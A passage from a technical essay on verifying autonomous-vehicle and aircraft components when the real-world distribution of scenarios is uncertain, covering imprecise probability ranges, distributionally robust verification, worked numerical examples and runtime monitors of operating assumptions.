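*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) estimates e for a set of test scenarios. It divides situations into 32 combinations, using two levels each of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. It compares each combination's share of the tests with its estimated share of real driving. Because driving recordings are limited, it reports e as a range.

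Even if a program matched the road perfectly and all 32 combinations were equally likely, a sample of 400 recordings would, by chance, be about 0.11 away from it on average. Reducing this to 0.02 would take about 12,300 recordings. Broader categories require less data but can hide real differences, for example if "adverse weather" means drizzle in the program and snow on the road.

L depends on the rarest situations. Suppose the program gives a situation a probability of 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that the situation is at most five times as common in reality, a tester needs about 6,000 independent recordings without it. Even if the program were exactly right, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of 6,000 recordings contained it.

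The shape of the prior also matters. If the program draws gaps from a bell curve and the real curve is 10% wider, a gap five standard deviations from the mean is eight times as likely in reality as in the program. The ratio keeps growing farther from the mean, so no finite L exists.

A uniform range is safer in this respect. If the program draws speeds uniformly from 5 to 25 metres per second, and real speeds follow a bell curve centred on 15 with a standard deviation of 3, then L is about 2.7. About 0.09% of real speeds fall outside the range and count towards u. But ratios for independent features multiply, so seven features like this would give an L of about 940, which is too large to be useful for a failure probability of 0.1%.

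In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the ratio D′(x)/D(x) from training and deployment trajectories. This estimate can correct for differences in common situations, but it can't establish a maximum over situations missing from both datasets.

The share u is easier to bound for features the recordings include. If all of 2,995 independent recordings match situations the program can generate, u is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The match has to cover every feature that affects the component, including those nobody labelled.

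### A range for the chance of rain

A tester who cannot justify a single probability can state a range. The braking component's satisfaction probability falls steadily as rain becomes more common, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends of the range. If the probability of rain is between 5% and 30%, the satisfaction probability is between 98.43% and 99.66%. A regulator who requires 99% cannot decide from these bounds whether to accept the component, because the 18.4% limit on rain from the first section lies between 5% and 30%.

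Imprecise probability is the general theory of such ranges. It replaces a single distribution with a set of them, called a credal set, and calculates the lowest and highest probability of an event over the set. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a programming language for this. In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to cross a road, and each succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Trying all four combinations of the extreme values gives a probability of crossing between 36% and 81%.

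The number of combinations doubles with every unknown, so seven ranges give 128 combinations. The language also offers a faster method whose bounds are always valid but can be too wide. This method compiles the whole program into a decision diagram, which is not feasible for a driving simulator, but a tester can apply the same calculation to pass rates already measured in each condition.

Liell-Cock and Staton give every unknown a name, and two choices with the same name share the same unknown probability. Suppose a company compares the first component with a second that passes 99.7% of dry runs and 94% of rainy ones. The second component's overall pass rate is between 97.99% and 99.42%, which overlaps with the first component's range. If the chance of rain were a separate unknown for each component, the company couldn't tell which was better. With one shared unknown, the first component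 is better whatever the chance of rain.

The relationship between two features can also be unknown. In the earlier example, rain and running pedestrians each occur in 10% of scenes, and the component fails in 20% of scenes with both. If that relationship is unknown, they could occur together in 0% to 10% of scenes, so the failure probability lies between 0% and 2%. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) calculates guaranteed bounds for neural networks when both the separate distributions and their dependence are uncertain. The method needs access to the network itself, so it can't replace simulation of a whole car.

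Data can narrow a range of estimates, as in the method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. Suppose the tester's initial estimates of rain run from 5% to 30%, and each estimate counts as much as 100 recordings. If 48 of 400 real recordings have rain, the updated estimates run from (5 + 48)/500 = 10.6% to (30 + 48)/500 = 15.6%. The braking component then scores between 99.14% and 99.38%, so it meets the 99% requirement under every estimate in the range.

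### Worst cases for a taxiing aircraft

Watson et al. calculated worst cases over sets of distributions for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. Its heading estimates were 91.25% accurate on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones.

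The calculation has three steps:

1. For each kind of lighting, count how often the network gives each estimate when the aircraft is in each position.
2. Combine these frequencies with a model of the controller and the aircraft's movement. This gives the chance of straying too far from the line from each starting position.
3. Find the worst allowed distribution of starting positions. The overall error probability is a weighted average of the chances from step 2, so a standard method called linear programming can find its maximum.

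Watson et al. considered three sets of starting distributions. At least 90% of starts had to be exactly on the line and pointing along it in the first set, near the line in the second, and at the far right in the third. The rest could be anywhere. The aircraft then drove for 20 time steps in one kind of lighting and 20 in another.

| Lighting | 90% on the line | 90% near the line | 90% at the far right |
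|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

The percentages are worst-case error probabilities. In the pooled row, the model samples new lighting at every step, in the proportions of the original dataset. The resulting 30.7% is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark.

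Most of the 3.0% in the first row comes from the 10% of starts that could be anywhere. The error probability from the worst starting position must be at least 21.5%, because the worst case in the last column is an average over starting positions and cannot exceed the highest value among them. Placing the 10% at that position adds at least 2.1 percentage points. An aircraft that always started exactly on the line would therefore have an error probability of about 1% or less.

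These worst cases cover uncertainty about the starting position but not about the network's accuracy, because the calculation treats the counted frequencies as exact. It also treats the network's errors at successive steps as independent once the position is known, but a network that misreads one dark image will probably misread the next, almost identical one.

### Every distribution within a certain distance

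Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the design that performs best under the worst distribution in a set. Verification is narrower because the design is fixed. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) formulates verification for neural networks as checking that a property holds for every input distribution in a given set. This set is often a ball, which contains every distribution within a certain distance of a central one.

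*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a ball to predict during a flight whether a drone will meet its requirement. It relies on conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from a predictor's past errors. For a bound that should hold 80% of the time, the ordinary margin covers about 80% of the errors in a set of simulated flights.

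Zhao and colleagues' robust bound allows for a change in the distribution of flights. With a total variation distance of 0.172, up to 17.2% of the probability could move to flights with larger errors, so the margin has to cover about 97% of the simulated errors for the bound to hold in 80% of flights. They tested this by reducing the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9. In 50 repetitions with 100 test flights each, the robust bound typically held in more than 80% of flights. When the requirement also covered communication between five drones, the ordinary bound held in fewer than 80%.

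A speed change of less than 2% produced an estimated distance of 0.172, and at a distance of 0.2 the method could not have given a finite margin. For a requirement that allows failure in only 0.1% of runs, the distance would have to stay below 0.001. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the distance from flights at the new speed, and a tester with hundreds of real flights could often count the failures directly instead.

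In *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (2023), Dutta, Caprio and colleagues consider every mixture of a central distribution and any other distribution over the same starting states, an approach similar to the bound with u. They trained small groups of neural networks to predict upper and lower limits on the performance of ten simulated robots and other systems. When the test distribution differed from the training data, these limits contained the true performance in 99% to 100% of runs. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below its 95% target for six of the ten systems.

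The tradeoff was often a much wider range, for example about 18 times as wide for a swimming robot. Dutta and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that training finds the exact optimum of a worst-case loss function, which ordinary neural network training does not ensure.

Total variation distance doesn't account for how similar two situations are. If every gap in a program is 20 metres and every real gap is 20.1 metres, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 metres, because it measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) certifies safety for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball by sampling only from the distribution at its centre and counting near-failures as failures.

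Suppose each real gap differs from a corresponding gap in the program by at most 0.5 metres, and changing the starting gap by 1 metre changes the smallest gap during a run by at most 2 metres. A tester can then count every run that comes within 1 metre of violating the contract as a failure. The 2-metre limit is difficult to prove, because a network that detects a car at 40 metres but misses it at 40.1 could turn a tiny change in the starting gap into a collision.

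### Averages, sensitivities and separate results

A tester could also put a probability distribution on the chance of rain. If every value from 5% to 30% is equally likely, the average chance of rain is 17.5% and the braking component's average pass rate is 99.04%. A regulator who saw only this pass rate would accept the component under a 99% requirement, although there is a 47% chance that the true pass rate is below 99%. The tester should therefore report both figures. Someone still has to justify the assumption that all values in the range are equally likely, which is stronger than assuming the range alone.

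Sensitivity analysis measures how much the score changes when one prior changes. For example, each percentage point added to the probability of rain lowers the braking component's score by 0.049 points. Repeating this for every feature, often by reusing saved runs, shows which priors are worth collecting more data on.

Changing how common one feature is at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Suppose a component fails in 20% of scenes that have both rain and a fast car, and in no other scenes. If 20% of scenes have rain and, independently, 25% have a fast car, the component fails in 1% of all scenes. Doubling either share raises this to 2%, but doubling both raises it to 4%.

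Reporting the pass rate for each condition separately avoids choosing a mix, though it takes more runs. The lowest of these pass rates is a lower bound for any mix of the conditions, as long as the distribution within each condition is right. For the braking component, that bound is 95%. Regulators still need a decision, so somebody has to weight the conditions or set a minimum pass rate for each.

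### Checking the assumptions while driving

Some assumptions can be checked after launch. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that nobody can confirm a contract's assumptions about the environment until that environment is fixed. They propose software that checks for violations during operation.

Sanjit Seshia and his co-authors build this into the design process in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), under the name introspective environment modelling. Designers look for assumptions, ideally the weakest possible, that guarantee the requirement and that the system can monitor efficiently while it runs. If the brakes work in light rain, for instance, assuming "no heavy rain" lets the car drive more often than assuming "no rain".

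In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and colleagues learn a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain. The monitor works from observations because a car can measure rain on its windscreen but may not be able to measure how slippery the road ahead is.

A monitor can make a claim much less dependent on the prior. Suppose the car pulls over whenever its monitor detects rain, which happens in 90% of rainy situations and 2% of dry ones. If 30% of all situations are rainy, then only 4.2% of the situations in which the car keeps driving are rainy. For any share of rain between 5% and 30%, the satisfaction probability when the car keeps driving now lies between 99.69% and 99.87%, which meets a 99% requirement.

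In exchange, the car won't drive in up to 28% of situations, and pulling over has its own risks. The monitor may also miss the most dangerous rain, for instance if spray blinds both the rain detector and the camera. If the component passed only 80% of the rainy situations that the monitor missed, the lower end of the range would fall to 99.07%.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for each condition they monitor. The examples in this table are invented.

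| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The assumption | No heavy rain |
| The signal and how often it updates | Rain sensor, once per second |
| The threshold | More than 5 millimetres per hour for 10 seconds |
| The response and its deadline | Pull over within 60 seconds |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | A remote operator |

The paper adds that monitors can fail too, through outdated information, wrong thresholds or so many alerts that people stop responding. Designers therefore need to specify what the car does when the monitor fails.

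A car can detect rain, but it takes data from many trips, such as a fleet's, to show that rain is more common than the program assumed. If the program has rain in 5% of trips, an operator could raise an alarm when at least 5 of 20 trips are rainy. The chance of an alarm would be 0.3% if the 5% figure were correct and 76% if the true share were 30%. The trips would have to be far enough apart that one storm did not account for several of them.

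### Useless bounds and arbitrary sets

Critics often object that worst-case sets give bounds too weak to use. Suppose gaps between cars average 25 metres with a standard deviation of 5, and a component fails when the gap is below 8 metres. A normal distribution gives a failure probability of 0.03%, but another distribution with the same average and standard deviation gives 8.0%. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) computes such worst cases when the average and spread are also uncertain, which can only weaken the bounds.

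The weak bounds partly come from distributions that no engineer would consider plausible, such as one that places 8% of all gaps just under 8 metres and almost all the others close to 26 metres. Requiring the distribution to have a single peak excludes these and lowers the worst case from 8.0% to 3.5%. Limits on named features usually help more. In the rain example, limiting the chance of rain to a range gave a lower bound of 98.43%, compared with 74.7% from a limit on total variation.

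Another objection is that the tester still makes an arbitrary choice, now about the size of the set. Dutta and colleagues present their method's lack of need for precise knowledge of how the distribution will change as an advantage, but the user still chooses how much of the mixture can come from another distribution. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the distance between the distributions is often unknown and treat it as a parameter that makes the result more conservative. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that robust control, an older field of engineering, commonly makes similar assumptions.

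A range is easier to defend than an exact number. Weather records might show that rain will make up between 5% and 30% of driving even if they can't justify exactly 17%. A company could still choose a narrow range to get a better result, so a reviewer should ask for evidence for both ends of the range.

The tester can also calculate how far the distribution could change before the claim fails, instead of choosing a size. For the aircraft, Watson et al. set a maximum error probability and find all the starting distributions that stay below it. For a test result of 99.9% and a requirement of 99%, the claim holds if e is at most 0.009, L is at most 10 or u is at most 0.9%. For the braking component, it holds if rain makes up no more than 18.4% of driving. A local traffic engineer could judge the rain limit from weather and traffic records, but would find it much harder to judge whether e is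 below 0.009.
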